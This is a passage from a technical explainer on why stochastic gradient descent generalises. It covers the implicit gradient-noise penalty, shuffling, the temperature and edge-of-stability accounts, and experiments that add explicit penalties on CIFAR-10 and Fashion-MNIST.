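After one epoch, the original flow is off by 0.035 and the modified flow by 0.007. Halving the step to η = 0.05 reduces these errors to 0.0094 and 0.0009, roughly a quarter and an eighth of their previous values, as expected for second- and third-order errors.

Each epoch of SGD maps the mean θ exactly to 0.63θ − 0.2, so the long-run mean is the fixed point of this map, −0.2/0.37 ≈ −0.541. *Error dynamics of mini-batch gradient descent with random reshuffling* (Lok, Sonthalia and Rebrova, 2024) gives an exact formula, valid at any step size, for the mean path in general least-squares problems. With more data than parameters, the limit of this path depends on η, as it does here. A gradient-flow analysis would miss this dependence.

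Both gradients lie at distance |θ + 2| from their average, so Γ = (θ + 2)², which is zero at θ = −2, where both gradients are −3. The full-gradient term (η/4)(2θ + 1)² has its minimum at −0.5, the same as the training loss, so the noise term causes the whole shift to −0.533, towards the point where the two gradients agree. Compared with −0.5, the modified minimum has a slightly higher training loss (0.751 instead of 0.750) and a lower Γ (2.15 instead of 2.25). Agreement between the gradients does not imply a good fit, since θ = −2 is far too low for both examples.

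### The part played by shuffling

Suppose SGD draws one example at random with replacement at every step. The four possible two-step sequences are equally likely and end at 0.19, −0.51, −0.23 and −0.17. Their mean is −0.18, which is also where two steps of full-batch descent end. Lok and colleagues prove that for least squares the mean path with replacement always equals the full-batch path, so its limit in this example is −0.5 whatever the learning rate.

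With independent draws, the same minibatch can be drawn again, and on average these repeats supply the pairs that shuffling leaves out. *On the Trajectories of SGD Without Replacement* (Beneventano, 2023) concludes that the systematic push towards low Γ arises only because the minibatches within an epoch are disjoint and therefore depend on one another. In the example, shuffling moves the mean from −0.18 to −0.20. This shift equals the predicted effect of the noise term alone, which moves θ by −(mη²/4B)∇Γ over an epoch, or −0.005 × 4 = −0.02 at θ = 0.

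Lan, Schäfer and Liu (2025) write in *A Bootstrap Perspective on Stochastic Gradient Descent* that SGD with replacement penalises Γ/B in the same way, but the two-example problem is a counterexample for the mean path. Sampling with replacement can still favour regions with low gradient noise by other means, though the derivation of the penalty does not cover those.

### What the derivation assumes

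The argument expands the loss in a Taylor series, so the loss has to be smooth. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and the input itself for positive ones. The loss of such a network has kinks, and the expansion holds only between them. Even for smooth losses, the full series of corrections in powers of η generally diverges, so one has to cut it off. In the toy model with loss θ²/2, the series breaks down at η = 1. Beyond that, every step jumps over the minimum, which a continuous flow along a line cannot do. Smith and colleagues therefore exclude the oscillations that appear when the learning rate is close to instability.

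The most demanding assumption is that mη is small. Strictly, mη times the curvature has to be small, because multiplying the loss by ten and dividing η by ten leaves the path of SGD unchanged. In the typical settings for image classifiers that Beneventano lists, mη runs from 0.004 to 470, and only the setting with a batch of 4,096 stayed below 1 throughout. Most of these settings also use momentum, which makes the effective step about ten times larger. In the experiments of Smith and colleagues, the best learning rate on CIFAR-10 was 1/64 with a batch of 32, which makes mη about 24. They call the assumption "an extreme approximation" and note that the error need not grow as batches shrink, provided η shrinks in proportion, because mη = Nη/B then stays the same. The error does grow with the size of the training set. At practical learning rates the formula is therefore an extrapolation of a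 leading term, and how far it holds has to be tested by experiment.

Beneventano relaxes this assumption. His analysis requires each epoch to move the parameters only a little, but it allows mη times the curvature to be large. Shuffling still adds a push towards lower gradient covariance, at full strength along flat directions. Along a direction with large curvature λ, the push weakens roughly in proportion to 1/(mηλ), as long as λ stays below about 1/η, and the mean path there follows that of SGD with replacement. On this account, SGD at practical learning rates penalises a weighted trace in which noise along flat directions counts most, so the unweighted Γ only roughly approximates the penalty. The weights in this trace change with the Hessian along the path, so no single modified loss describes all of training.

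The result also concerns the mean over many possible minibatch orders, and a single run can end some distance from that mean. In the two-example problem, one epoch ends 0.03 to either side of it. In the long run the epoch-end positions scatter around −0.541 with a standard deviation of 0.039, nearly as large as the shift of 0.041 that the penalty is meant to explain. Smith and colleagues describe removing most of the scatter by running every second epoch through the same minibatches as the epoch before, in reverse order. Two epochs in the same order end at −0.375 or −0.277, depending on which example comes first. With the second epoch reversed, they end at −0.315 or −0.337, and the modified flow reaches −0.317.

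Γ must also be finite. It always is over a finite training set, but if the per-example gradients have heavy tails, a few examples dominate the average and Γ can keep growing as the set grows. The penalty then has no stable size. The learning rate must also stay constant over the epoch. When a schedule lowers η, the penalty weakens, so the modified loss changes during training. The formula applies only to plain SGD. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) and other papers listed in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) derive the corresponding corrections for Adam and for momentum.

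### When every example can be fitted

The minimum moved in the two-example problem because no value of θ minimizes both examples' losses. If the second loss is instead (3/2)(θ − 1)², each example's loss has its minimum at θ = 1. The gradients are then θ − 1 and 3(θ − 1), Γ is (θ − 1)², and both the original and the modified loss have their minimum at 1.

The same happens in any network that can interpolate, meaning that it can fit every training example so closely that each example's gradient is near zero. At a perfect fit every minibatch gradient is zero, so the penalty is zero too. Because the penalty is never negative, the original and modified losses have the same global minima. For such networks the penalty can affect the result only by changing which of the many perfect fits training reaches.

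Barrett and Dherin illustrate this with a model that has two parameters, a and b, and predicts ab·x. Take a single training example with input 1 and target 1, so that the loss is ½(1 − ab)². Every point on the curve ab = 1 is a perfect fit. Write r for the error 1 − ab. A gradient step changes a to a + ηrb and b to b + ηra, and a line of algebra gives

new (a² − b²) = (1 − η²r²) × old (a² − b²)

Gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant, but finite steps shrink it while the error r is nonzero, and larger η shrinks it more. For example, one step with η = 0.1 from a = 2 and b = 0 leaves a at 2 and moves b to 0.2, so a² − b² falls from 4 to 3.96. Larger steps therefore end closer to a = b, the point on the curve where the parameters are smallest and the loss is flattest.

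This selection depends on the model being nonlinear in its parameters. For linear least squares with at least as many parameters as examples, Lok and colleagues find that the mean of shuffled SGD typically converges to the same solution as full-batch descent, whatever the step size, although the two take different paths.

### The older picture: noise with a temperature

Before 2021 most theoretical work attributed the effect of η/B to randomness. Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2017), in *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD*, treat each minibatch gradient as the full gradient plus Gaussian noise with covariance K/B, independent from step to step. For small η the updates then approximate a stochastic differential equation, which is a flow with continuous random shaking:

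dθ = −∇L dt + √(η/B) K^½ dW

Here dW is the random input and K^½ is a matrix square root of K. The learning rate and the batch size enter only through η/B. If the noise is equally strong in all directions, the equation's solution behaves in the long run like a particle in a heat bath whose temperature is η/B times the noise variance. At low temperature the particle settles in the deepest minimum. As the temperature rises, depth matters less and width matters more, so the particle spends more time in wide minima.

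In the two-example problem, the temperature picture predicts a long-run mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of √(ηΓ/(2BH)), which is 0.24. This closely matches SGD with independent draws, which has a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25. It is a poor match for SGD with shuffling, where the epoch-end standard deviation is only 0.04 and the mean has moved to −0.541. In the temperature picture, the ratio η/B sets the variance of the iterates around the minimum, whereas in the modified loss it sets a bias, which is a shift in their mean.

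Smith and colleagues object to the temperature picture for two reasons. First, practitioners shuffle, and with shuffling the noise cancels over an epoch to first order in η. Second, the stochastic equation is exact only as η goes to zero, where the temperature also goes to zero and SGD becomes plain gradient flow. A nonzero temperature requires a nonzero η, which introduces corrections of order η² that the equation leaves out. Beneventano adds that the contrast between variance and bias is incomplete, because other researchers have shown that independent noise can also produce a systematic drift through higher-order terms in the expansion. This drift does not appear in the two-example problem because its losses are quadratic.

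The temperature and penalty accounts both predict that runs with the same η/B will match, so such a match cannot decide between them. In 2017, for example, Jastrzębski and colleagues found closely matching learning curves on CIFAR-10 for a learning rate of 0.001 with a batch of 128 and a learning rate of 0.005 with a batch of 640. Smith and colleagues therefore designed a procedure for which the accounts make different predictions. It takes n small steps of size η/n on each minibatch before moving to the next one. To first order, the total movement per minibatch is the same as in ordinary SGD, so the temperature is the same. But each gradient is now computed after the earlier steps on the same minibatch, which restores most of the missing pairs and shrinks the penalty to (η/4mn)Σₖ‖∇L̂ₖ‖². When they trained Wide-ResNets this way, test accuracy fell as n rose, which fits the penalty account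 but not the temperature account.

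## Experiments that put the derived penalty into the loss

If large steps help because they act like a penalty on minibatch gradients, then adding that penalty to the loss should give the same benefit at a small learning rate. In the two-example problem, gradient flow on the penalised loss settled close to the long-run mean of SGD. Smith and colleagues tested this prediction on image classifiers in 2021.

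They replaced the learning rate in the modified loss with a separate coefficient κ, so that each minibatch contributes

L̂ₖ(θ) + (κ/4)‖∇L̂ₖ(θ)‖²

This is the gradient-norm penalty, and κ can now vary while η stays small. The factor of 4 puts κ on the same scale as η, so a run with a very small η and κ = 2⁻⁶ should resemble a run with η = 2⁻⁶ and no penalty.

### The penalty at a small learning rate

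The gradient of the penalty involves second derivatives, so training typically takes 5 to 10 times as much computation. Smith and colleagues therefore chose a small network, a 10-1 Wide-ResNet (ten layers, at the narrowest width), and trained it on CIFAR-10 with a batch size of 32 for 6,400 epochs. To stay close to the derivation, they left out momentum, batch normalisation and learning-rate decay, but they kept weight decay and the usual random crops and flips. They trained seven networks for each setting, took the highest test accuracy each one reached during training, and averaged the best five. This slightly inflates the reported accuracy for every setting, so small differences between neighbouring settings mean little.

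At a learning rate of η = 2⁻⁹, adding the penalty with coefficient κ = 2⁻⁶ gave significantly higher test accuracy late in training. Two further series of runs varied κ with η fixed at 2⁻⁹, and varied η with no penalty. Test accuracy rose and then fell in both series, and the best κ and the best η were both 2⁻⁶, or about 0.016. Raising either one also lowered the mean squared norm of the minibatch gradients at the end of training. The final training losses, measured without the penalty, were similar for large κ and large η. The implicit penalty may therefore partly explain why training with large steps often stalls at a training loss above zero.

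A match between two best values could be luck, particularly when all the reported optima are powers of two. A more demanding check is whether large learning rates keep their advantage once the explicit penalty is added. Without the penalty, the rate with the best test accuracy (2⁻⁶) was 16 times the rate with the best training accuracy (2⁻¹⁰). With κ = 2⁻⁶, both were 2⁻⁸. The paper's appendix instead gives 2⁻⁹ as the best rate for training accuracy, which would make the original gap eightfold. The size of the gap depends on the training budget in any case, because smaller rates had not converged after 6,400 epochs. The closing of the gap is the best evidence in these experiments that the penalty accounts for much of the benefit of large learning rates, but it comes from one small network on one dataset.

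The derivation also predicts how the penalty should scale with batch size, because the noise term is proportional to η/B. In plain training, different batch sizes reached similar test accuracy when η/B was the same, as long as the batch was not too large, but the temperature picture predicts this too. In a more informative experiment, Smith and colleagues fixed η at 2⁻⁹, trained for 10 million steps and varied κ and B. Test accuracy was similar whenever κ/B was the same. Doubling both κ and B at fixed η halves the temperature, yet test accuracy stayed similar. They lacked the computing power to test very large batches, where both scaling rules should fail.

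### Repeating updates on one minibatch

Smith and colleagues split each update into n smaller steps on the same minibatch, a procedure they call n-step SGD. This weakens the implicit penalty without changing the temperature. The n steps have n(n − 1)/2 pairs of an earlier and a later step, while a flow would have n²/2. The missing fraction is 1/n, so the penalty shrinks to 1/n of its single-step strength. Its strength therefore depends on η/n, which they call the bare learning rate.

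For the two-example problem with η = 0.1, the exact long-run mean of shuffled n-step SGD is −0.541 for n = 1, −0.507 for n = 4 and −0.500 for n = 16. The minimum of the training loss is at −0.5, so the shift that the penalty causes has almost vanished at n = 16. The scatter of the epoch-end positions around the mean falls only from 0.039 to 0.034.

On CIFAR-10, Smith and colleagues used a larger network, a 16-4 Wide-ResNet, with a batch size of 32 and 400 epochs. They kept the learning rate constant for the first half of training, then halved it after every further tenth of training, and tuned its initial value separately for each n. The best test accuracy fell from 93.5% at n = 1 to 88.8% at n = 16, even though the n = 16 runs made 16 times as many updates. Smaller n still gave higher test accuracy when every run had the same number of updates, and when they also tuned the number of epochs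 for each n.

The temperature picture does not predict this drop, because splitting the steps leaves the temperature unchanged. Under that picture, n = 1 and n = 16 should reach similar test accuracy after the same number of epochs.

The drop of 4.7 points depends on both the strength of the penalty and the bare learning rate at which training becomes unstable, so it is not a clean measurement of the penalty. If the bare learning rate could be the same for every n, the penalty would be the same too, and the derivation would predict no drop in accuracy. Smith and colleagues found that training with larger n became unstable at a lower bare learning rate. They attribute the drop to this limit, because it keeps the penalty weak. The derivation gives the strength of the penalty at a given bare rate, but not the rate at which training becomes unstable.

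### A looser match on Fashion-MNIST

Smith and colleagues repeated the tests on Fashion-MNIST, which has 60,000 small greyscale training images of clothing in ten classes. They trained a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 4,096 units each, using a batch size of 16 and no weight decay or data augmentation. Unlike the Wide-ResNet, this network reached 100% training accuracy whenever the learning rate was not too large.

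Test accuracy again rose and fell with κ much as it did with η, but the best values no longer agreed. The best learning rate was 2⁻⁵, while the best coefficient, at η = 2⁻⁹, was 2⁻², eight times larger. The mismatch is smaller at equal test accuracy, since κ = 2⁻⁴, only twice the best learning rate, already matched that rate's accuracy. Raising κ further improved accuracy beyond what any learning rate achieved. This may be because a larger η, besides strengthening the penalty, increases the higher-order errors and brings training closer to instability, so test accuracy may start to fall before the penalty reaches its most useful strength. If so, the best learning rate partly depends on where those side effects set in, and the exact agreement on CIFAR-10 was partly chance.

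The n-step results on Fashion-MNIST fit the derivation better in one respect, because test accuracy depended on the bare learning rate η/n and not on η. At the same bare rate, 16-step SGD has a temperature 16 times as high as ordinary SGD, yet the two scored about the same. This contradicts the temperature explanation more directly than the drop on CIFAR-10 does. But the best accuracy did not fall as n rose, because runs with larger n could use the same bare rates. Smith and colleagues speculate that the gradients of different examples in this very large network are close to orthogonal, in which case repeated steps on one minibatch would do little harm to the fit on the others.

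Lan and colleagues ran another version of the penalty test in 2025, also on Fashion-MNIST. They trained a network with two convolutional layers for 400 epochs with a batch size of 32, and added a multiple of the squared minibatch gradient norm to the loss. The baseline already used tuned weight decay. Weak penalties consistently lowered the average test loss. Strong penalties helped more at small learning rates but could do harm at larger ones. This pattern would be expected if the learning rate's implicit penalty adds to the explicit one and the total can become too strong, although instability at large learning rates could also produce it. Training took about 2.2 times as long with the penalty.

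### The derivation's assumption and the actual learning rates

The derivation assumes that mη is small, but at the best learning rate it is about 24 on CIFAR-10 and about 117 on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10, even the penalised runs, with η = 2⁻⁹, had an mη of about 3. Reducing mη to 0.1 there would take a learning rate of about 0.00006, roughly 240 times smaller than the best one.

In Beneventano's analysis, which allows large mη, the implicit penalty weakens along steep directions. At the best CIFAR-10 setting, this weakening begins at a curvature of about 0.04. The explicit penalty acts on all directions alike, so on this account a run with κ = 2⁻⁶ and a run with η = 2⁻⁶ have different penalties. The agreement between the best κ and the best η then suggests either that gradient noise along flat directions matters most for test accuracy or that the agreement is partly accidental.

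Some of the experimental findings don't depend on the derivation and hold whatever the size of mη. Penalising minibatch gradients at a fixed learning rate raised test accuracy, and with the penalty, the best learning rate for the test set no longer exceeded the best one for training. So the penalty is enough to produce much of the benefit in this network. The claim that large steps lower the gradient norms through this term, with strength η/4, does depend on the derivation. Large steps could also lower them in other ways, such as by making training unstable where the loss curves steeply. Smith and colleagues concluded that their analysis can explain most of the benefit on CIFAR-10, but left open whether oscillations near instability also contribute in some networks.

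In 2026, Rudoler and colleagues measured the penalty more directly, along the training path of full-batch gradient descent. They computed how far the actual updates departed from gradient flow on the original loss, then estimated what multiple of the gradient of ‖∇L‖² best explained the difference. Their estimates recovered the coefficient η/4 that Barrett and Dherin had predicted. Full-batch descent has no gradient noise, so this result supports the full-gradient part of the formula but leaves the part with Γ unmeasured. Rudoler and colleagues also distinguish recovering the right coefficient from recovering a model that behaves the same after retraining with the explicit penalty. The CIFAR-10 experiments of Smith and colleagues are closer to the second test, which a penalty can pass without being the mechanism at work in the original training.

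### Full-batch training with a penalty

The penalty depends on how the training set is split into minibatches, but computing it doesn't require drawing them at random or updating on them one at a time. Adding the penalty to the loss in full-batch training should therefore give the benefit of small batches without their noise. *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization* (Geiping, Goldblum et al., 2021) tested this with a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10.

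Their baseline, a well-tuned SGD run with momentum and a batch size of 128, made 117,000 updates over 300 epochs and classified 95.70% of held-out images correctly. Full-batch descent made only 300 updates over the same number of epochs and reached 75.42%. They then changed the full-batch procedure in stages, keeping the random crops and flips throughout.

| Procedure | Highest learning rate | Held-out accuracy |
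|---|---|---|
| SGD, batch of 128, 300 epochs | 0.1 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, 300 epochs | 0.1 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, 3,000 epochs | 0.4 | 87.36% |
| Gradient clipping added | 0.4 | 93.85% |
| Penalty on blocks of 128 added | 0.4 | 94.70% |
| Penalty on blocks of 32 instead | 0.4 | 94.97% |
| Blocks of 128, learning rate doubled | 0.8 | 95.54% |
| Blocks of 32, learning rate doubled | 0.8 | 95.68% |

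The longer schedule raised the learning rate gradually over the first 400 steps, but the training loss still sometimes jumped before recovering. Clipping scales any gradient with a norm above 0.25 down to that norm, which limits how far one update can move the parameters. With clipping, the training loss ended at about 0.0017, the same as for SGD, but accuracy on held-out images was still almost two points lower. Longer training and clipping therefore fixed the optimisation problem but did not close the gap in generalisation.

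The penalty closed that remaining gap. Geiping and colleagues split the training set into fixed blocks, computed the gradient of each, and penalised the average squared norm with coefficient η/4, as in the modified loss of Smith and colleagues. To save compute, they approximated the gradient of the penalty by moving the parameters a tiny distance along each block's gradient, computing the gradient again and taking the difference, which takes one extra forward and backward pass. Smaller blocks helped, as the formula suggests, because their gradients contain more of the noise. Adding the same penalty to the SGD baseline raised accuracy only from 95.70% to 95.81%, which fits the idea that SGD already has a penalty of this kind.

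The last step in the table doubles the learning rate η, which also doubles the penalty because its coefficient is tied to η. Doubling η without the penalty lowered accuracy slightly, from 93.85% to 93.75%, so larger steps alone do not explain the gain. Clipping was also needed, since a run with the penalty on blocks of 32 but no clipping reached only 91.08%.

The experiment is also not a precise test of the formula. The noise part of the penalty scales with the learning rate divided by the block size, which is 0.8/32 for the final full-batch run and 0.1/128 for SGD. By the formula for plain SGD, the explicit penalty is then 32 times the implicit one it is meant to replace. Momentum raises the effective step of SGD, so the true ratio is probably smaller, but the experiment doesn't show that the two penalties were equally strong.

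With the same recipe and blocks of 32, a ResNet-50, a ResNet-152 and a DenseNet-121 scored 96.06% to 96.21%, slightly above their SGD baselines. A VGG-16, an older design without shortcut connections, scored 93.91% with a looser clipping threshold, against 94.42% for SGD. *Disentangling the Mechanisms Behind Implicit Regularization in SGD* (Novack, Kaur and colleagues, 2022) later compared this penalty with the Fisher penalty in large-batch training on several datasets.

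### Whether randomness is needed

Random crops and flips still made the gradients noisy in these runs, so Geiping and colleagues removed them. Without augmentation, the full-batch recipe reached 89.17%, compared with 84.32% for SGD at its usual settings and 90.07% for SGD with a doubled learning rate. They also generated ten augmented copies of every image in advance and trained on this fixed set of 500,000. Full-batch descent then had no randomness after initialisation and reached 95.11%, while SGD on the same images reached 95.20%. Good test accuracy on CIFAR-10 therefore does not require random sampling, and randomness alone cannot fully explain it.

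Adding noise to full-batch descent did not work as a substitute. Two simple kinds of random noise gave 61.41% and 79.25%, compared with 75.42% without noise. Lan and colleagues found something similar in a two-parameter problem, where SGD had a mean test loss of 5.33, while gradient descent stayed above 10 both with and without data-independent Gaussian noise. SGD spent most of its time where the trace of the gradient covariance was small. The preference for parameters where the examples' gradients agree seems to be what matters, and data-independent noise does not produce it.

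Baseline SGD reached 95.70% both with shuffling and with minibatches drawn with replacement. This is hard to reconcile with the shuffling derivation, because in the two-example problem and in Beneventano's analysis, only shuffling shifts the mean path towards low gradient noise. Either sampling with replacement reaches similar solutions through another mechanism, such as the drift from higher-order terms, or the shift in the mean path is not what gives SGD its advantage in this network.

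The full-batch runs also took ten times as many passes through the data as SGD, so they are evidence about the mechanism, not a practical method. They don't rule out statistical descriptions of training. Geiping and colleagues point out that full-batch descent could move chaotically over the loss of a deep network even without random input, and their experiments cannot determine whether it does.

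## Training at the limit of stability

The penalty on gradient noise comes from an expansion for small steps, but the learning rates that work best in practice are not small. A second account considers steps large enough to bring training close to failing. Early in training, the curvature of the loss surface tends to increase until the learning rate is too large for it and the parameters begin to overshoot, which stops the curvature from rising further. With a larger learning rate, this happens sooner and at a lower curvature. Gradient noise tends to rise and fall with curvature, so large steps would keep both low.

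### The steepest curvature a step can follow

Suppose the loss along one direction is ½λθ², which has curvature λ. The gradient is λθ, so one step of gradient descent gives

θₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηλ) θₜ

The parameter approaches the minimum only if 1 − ηλ lies between −1 and 1, which means λ < 2/η. At η = 0.1 the limit is 20. With λ = 19, each step multiplies θ by −0.9, so the parameter crosses the minimum and lands a little closer to it. With λ = 21 the factor is −1.1, and after 50 steps the parameter is 117 times as far away as at the start. A quadratic loss in many parameters splits into independent directions, the eigenvectors of the Hessian, and each follows this rule with its own curvature. Full-batch descent is therefore stable only if the largest Hessian eigenvalue, which many papers call the sharpness, is below 2/η.

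In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained networks with full-batch gradient descent at a range of learning rates. They found that the sharpness rose to the stability limit of 2/η and then hovered around that value. The parameters oscillated along the direction of highest curvature and the loss fluctuated from step to step, but it still fell over longer stretches. They named this regime the edge of stability, and the earlier rise in sharpness progressive sharpening.

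A pure quadratic would diverge past the limit. A network survives because its curvature changes as the parameters move. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, build on an explanation that Damian and colleagues published in 2023. Parameters that sit a distance x from the valley floor along the steepest direction add about ½Sx² to the loss, where S is the sharpness. Gradient descent lowers the loss, so it also lowers S, and this pull grows with x². Write y for the amount by which S exceeds 2/η. Leaving out smaller terms, the two quantities follow

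xₜ₊₁ = −(1 + ηyₜ) xₜ

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + η(α − ½βxₜ²)

Here α is the rate at which ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and β measures how strongly the oscillation in x lowers it. The oscillation grows while y is positive. Once x² passes 2α/β, y falls and turns negative. The oscillation then shrinks, and the sharpness starts to rise again.

This feedback operates near the edge. Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, asks why descent gets there in the first place. Let d be one step and r a weighted average of the curvature along it. The loss then changes by −‖d‖²(2 − ηr)/(2η), and summing over a run gives

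Σ ‖d‖² (2/η − r) = 2 × (loss at the start − loss at the end)

The loss can fall only so far, so the right-hand side has an upper bound. If the sum of the squared step lengths grows without bound, the average of r, weighted by ‖d‖², must approach 2/η. If a run settles quickly, the average can stay well below 2/η. In the toy model with loss θ²/2 and η = 0.1, the squared steps add up to only 0.053, and the average curvature is 20 − 1/0.053 ≈ 1, which is the true value. With a small enough learning rate, a network could finish training without reaching the limit of stability.

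### The limit with minibatches

With minibatches, the curvature that a step meets depends on which examples it uses. Let example i have curvature hᵢ along the steepest direction, let λ be the mean of these curvatures and s their standard deviation, and suppose that every example's loss has its minimum at the same point. A minibatch with average curvature h multiplies the distance to that point by 1 − ηh. The mean squared distance therefore changes by the average of (1 − ηh)², which is (1 − ηλ)² plus η² times the variance of h. That variance has the same dependence on B and N as the variance of the minibatch gradient, so SGD is stable along this direction if

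(1 − ηλ)² + s²η²(N − B)/(B(N − 1)) ≤ 1

Wu, Ma and E derived this condition in 2018. When N is much larger than B, it simplifies to

λ + s²/(Bλ) ≤ 2/η

If η = 0.1 and s equals λ, so that curvatures vary between examples by about their average size, the largest stable curvature is 20 for the full batch, 19.8 for a batch of 100, 18.2 for a batch of 10, and 10 for a batch of 1. Batches of 10 or more therefore lower the limit substantially only if the curvatures vary much more than this. With s five times λ, the limit for a batch of 10 falls to 5.7. The term with s²/B then dominates, and the limit depends on the learning rate and batch size mainly through η/B.

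Under this condition, SGD cannot stay at some minima where full-batch gradient descent would settle. *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* (2020) describes a run that switched from gradient descent to SGD shortly before converging. The parameters left the minimum they had been approaching and eventually reached another one with a slightly smaller test error. Since (1 − ηλ)² is never negative, the condition also keeps s below √B/η, so SGD tends toward minima where the examples have similar curvatures. For a convolutional network trained on Fashion-MNIST, the spread at the solutions was just below the predicted limit.

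### The break-even point

In 2020, Jastrzębski and colleagues applied this condition to the early phase of training. They define the break-even point as the first moment the left side reaches 1, which puts SGD on the verge of instability along the steepest direction.

The break-even model assumes that each example's loss is quadratic along the steepest direction of the Hessian, with its own curvature. It also assumes that this is the noisiest direction of the gradient covariance K, and that the largest eigenvalues of the two matrices are proportional. Two further assumptions describe how training evolves. If training is unstable, the next step lowers the largest Hessian eigenvalue and moves the parameters further from the minimum. If training is stable, the eigenvalue keeps rising and the distance to the minimum keeps shrinking until a further rise would cause instability. These two assumptions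 nearly assume the conclusion that curvature cannot rise past the break-even point, so the model is useful mainly for its predictions about real networks.

Jastrzębski and colleagues make two conjectures about training with a larger learning rate or a smaller batch. The variance reduction conjecture is that the largest eigenvalues of K and H peak at lower values. The pre-conditioning conjecture is that the smallest non-zero eigenvalues come closer to the largest ones, and that the traces of K and H also peak lower. Their reasoning for the second is that instability along the steepest direction restrains the largest eigenvalue and has less effect on the others.

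They tested both on a network with four convolutional layers, trained on CIFAR-10 with a batch of 128.

| Quantity | η = 0.1 | η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak of the largest eigenvalue of K | 0.68 | 3.30 |
| Peak of the largest eigenvalue of H | 26.27 | 211.17 |
| Full-batch limit 2/η | 20 | 200 |
| Peak ratio of smallest to largest eigenvalue of K | 0.37 | 0.24 |

With a learning rate ten times smaller, the largest Hessian eigenvalue peaked eight times higher, close to the tenfold increase expected from a limit proportional to 1/η. Both peaks lie slightly above 2/η, although the SGD condition puts the limit at or below that value. The excess could arise because Jastrzębski and colleagues estimated H from about 5% of the training images, or because a peak also records brief overshoots. The peaks came early, at about 60% training accuracy, around the time single steps began to raise the training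 loss. Faster learning does not explain the difference between the runs, because at equal training accuracy the run with the smaller learning rate had a larger eigenvalue of K.

The ratio in the last row needs a more cautious reading because K was estimated from 25 minibatch gradients. That leaves at most 24 non-zero eigenvalues, so the "smallest" eigenvalue is only the smallest in that sample. The ratio shows that the noise is more evenly spread over the corresponding directions, but gives little information about the rest.

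Smaller batches also lowered the trace of K. At a learning rate of 0.05, it peaked at 5.56 when training used batches of 10 and at 10.86 when it used batches of 100. Both measurements used gradients on batches of 128, so they compare the points that training reached without the extra noise of small batches. Converted to the actual batch sizes with the 1/B rule, the noise in a step is about 71 for batches of 10 and 14 for batches of 100. Steps with the smaller batch were still about five times as noisy, though batch size alone would give a factor of ten.

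Both conjectures held in two larger settings, where Jastrzębski and colleagues varied only the learning rate. They trained the language model BERT further to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and they trained DenseNet-121 for ten epochs on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. In other experiments, raising the momentum had a similar effect to raising the learning rate, and cutting the learning rate tenfold after epoch 100 did not change the order of the runs.

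Adding batch normalisation to the small network did not remove the effect. The top eigenvalue of K was large at the start of training, then fell at every learning rate except the lowest, 0.001, where it peaked at 12.05. The plain network's peak was 3.30 at a learning rate of 0.01. Jastrzębski and colleagues conclude that batch normalisation smooths the loss surface only when the learning rate is high. Comparing the two peaks shows that batch normalisation doesn't guarantee low noise, but not how much it contributes, because the runs also differ in learning rate. The one exception to the pattern was that the normalised network had a lower ratio of smallest to largest eigenvalue with batches of 10 than with larger batches.

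### What settles at 2/η under SGD

In minibatch training, the sharpness usually levels off below 2/η, and lower for smaller batches. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found another quantity that does settle at 2/η. They call it batch sharpness:

E[∇L̂ᵀ Ĥ ∇L̂] / E‖∇L̂‖²

Here ∇L̂ and Ĥ are the gradient and Hessian of the same minibatch, and E averages over minibatches. Batch sharpness measures the curvature of each minibatch's loss along the step computed from that minibatch.

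Batch sharpness can differ from ordinary sharpness, as an example with two parameters, a and b, shows. Suppose one training example has loss 10a² and the other 10b². Each has curvature 20 along its own parameter and none along the other. The average loss is 5a² + 5b², which has curvature 10 in every direction, so the sharpness is 10. With a batch of 1, every step moves along a direction where the minibatch loss has curvature 20, so the batch sharpness is 20. At η = 0.1, full-batch descent reaches the minimum in one step, but each step of single-example SGD only flips the sign of a or b, so the average loss never falls. This is the earlier case of s = λ and B = 1, where the limit on the average curvature was 10.

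Andreyev and Beneventano trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a small ResNet on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images. Batch sharpness rose and then settled near 2/η regardless of batch size. Raising the learning rate or shrinking the batch partway through training caused a spike in the loss, after which batch sharpness settled at the new 2/η. Lowering the learning rate or enlarging the batch let the curvature climb again. The ordinary sharpness was below both the old and the new threshold, so if it had set the limit, raising the learning rate or shrinking the batch should have had no effect.

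The interventions matter because SGD oscillates even when it is stable. With a constant learning rate, minibatch noise keeps the parameters moving around any minimum where the per-example gradients differ. A larger learning rate widens this movement without driving the parameters away from it. Only oscillation caused by curvature produces the spikes, and in these experiments the spikes appeared only after batch sharpness had reached 2/η.

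Andreyev and Beneventano also compared SGD with full-batch descent plus artificial noise. Noise that was equally strong in all directions, or that copied only the diagonal of SGD's noise covariance, left the sharpness at about the full-batch level. Randomly reweighting the training examples, which also changes the Hessian at each step, lowered the sharpness. On this evidence, small batches flatten the loss because the curvature varies from step to step, and adding random noise to the gradient is not enough.

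They left open why the ordinary sharpness ends up where it does. Liao and colleagues propose an answer by adding noise to the two equations for x and y. The swing along the steepest direction becomes

xₜ₊₁ = −(1 + ηyₜ) xₜ − ηζₜ

where ζ is the gradient noise along that direction, with variance σ². For the sharpness to hold steady, x² must still average 2α/β. For the average of x² to hold steady as well, the first term must shrink x² by as much as the noise adds, which requires y to be negative. Solving for a small y gives

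sharpness ≈ 2/η − ηβσ²/(4α)

Gradient noise adds to the oscillations that reduce the curvature, so the effects raising and lowering the curvature balance below the stability threshold. Smaller batches widen the gap between the curvature and the threshold because the noise variance σ² is proportional to 1/B.

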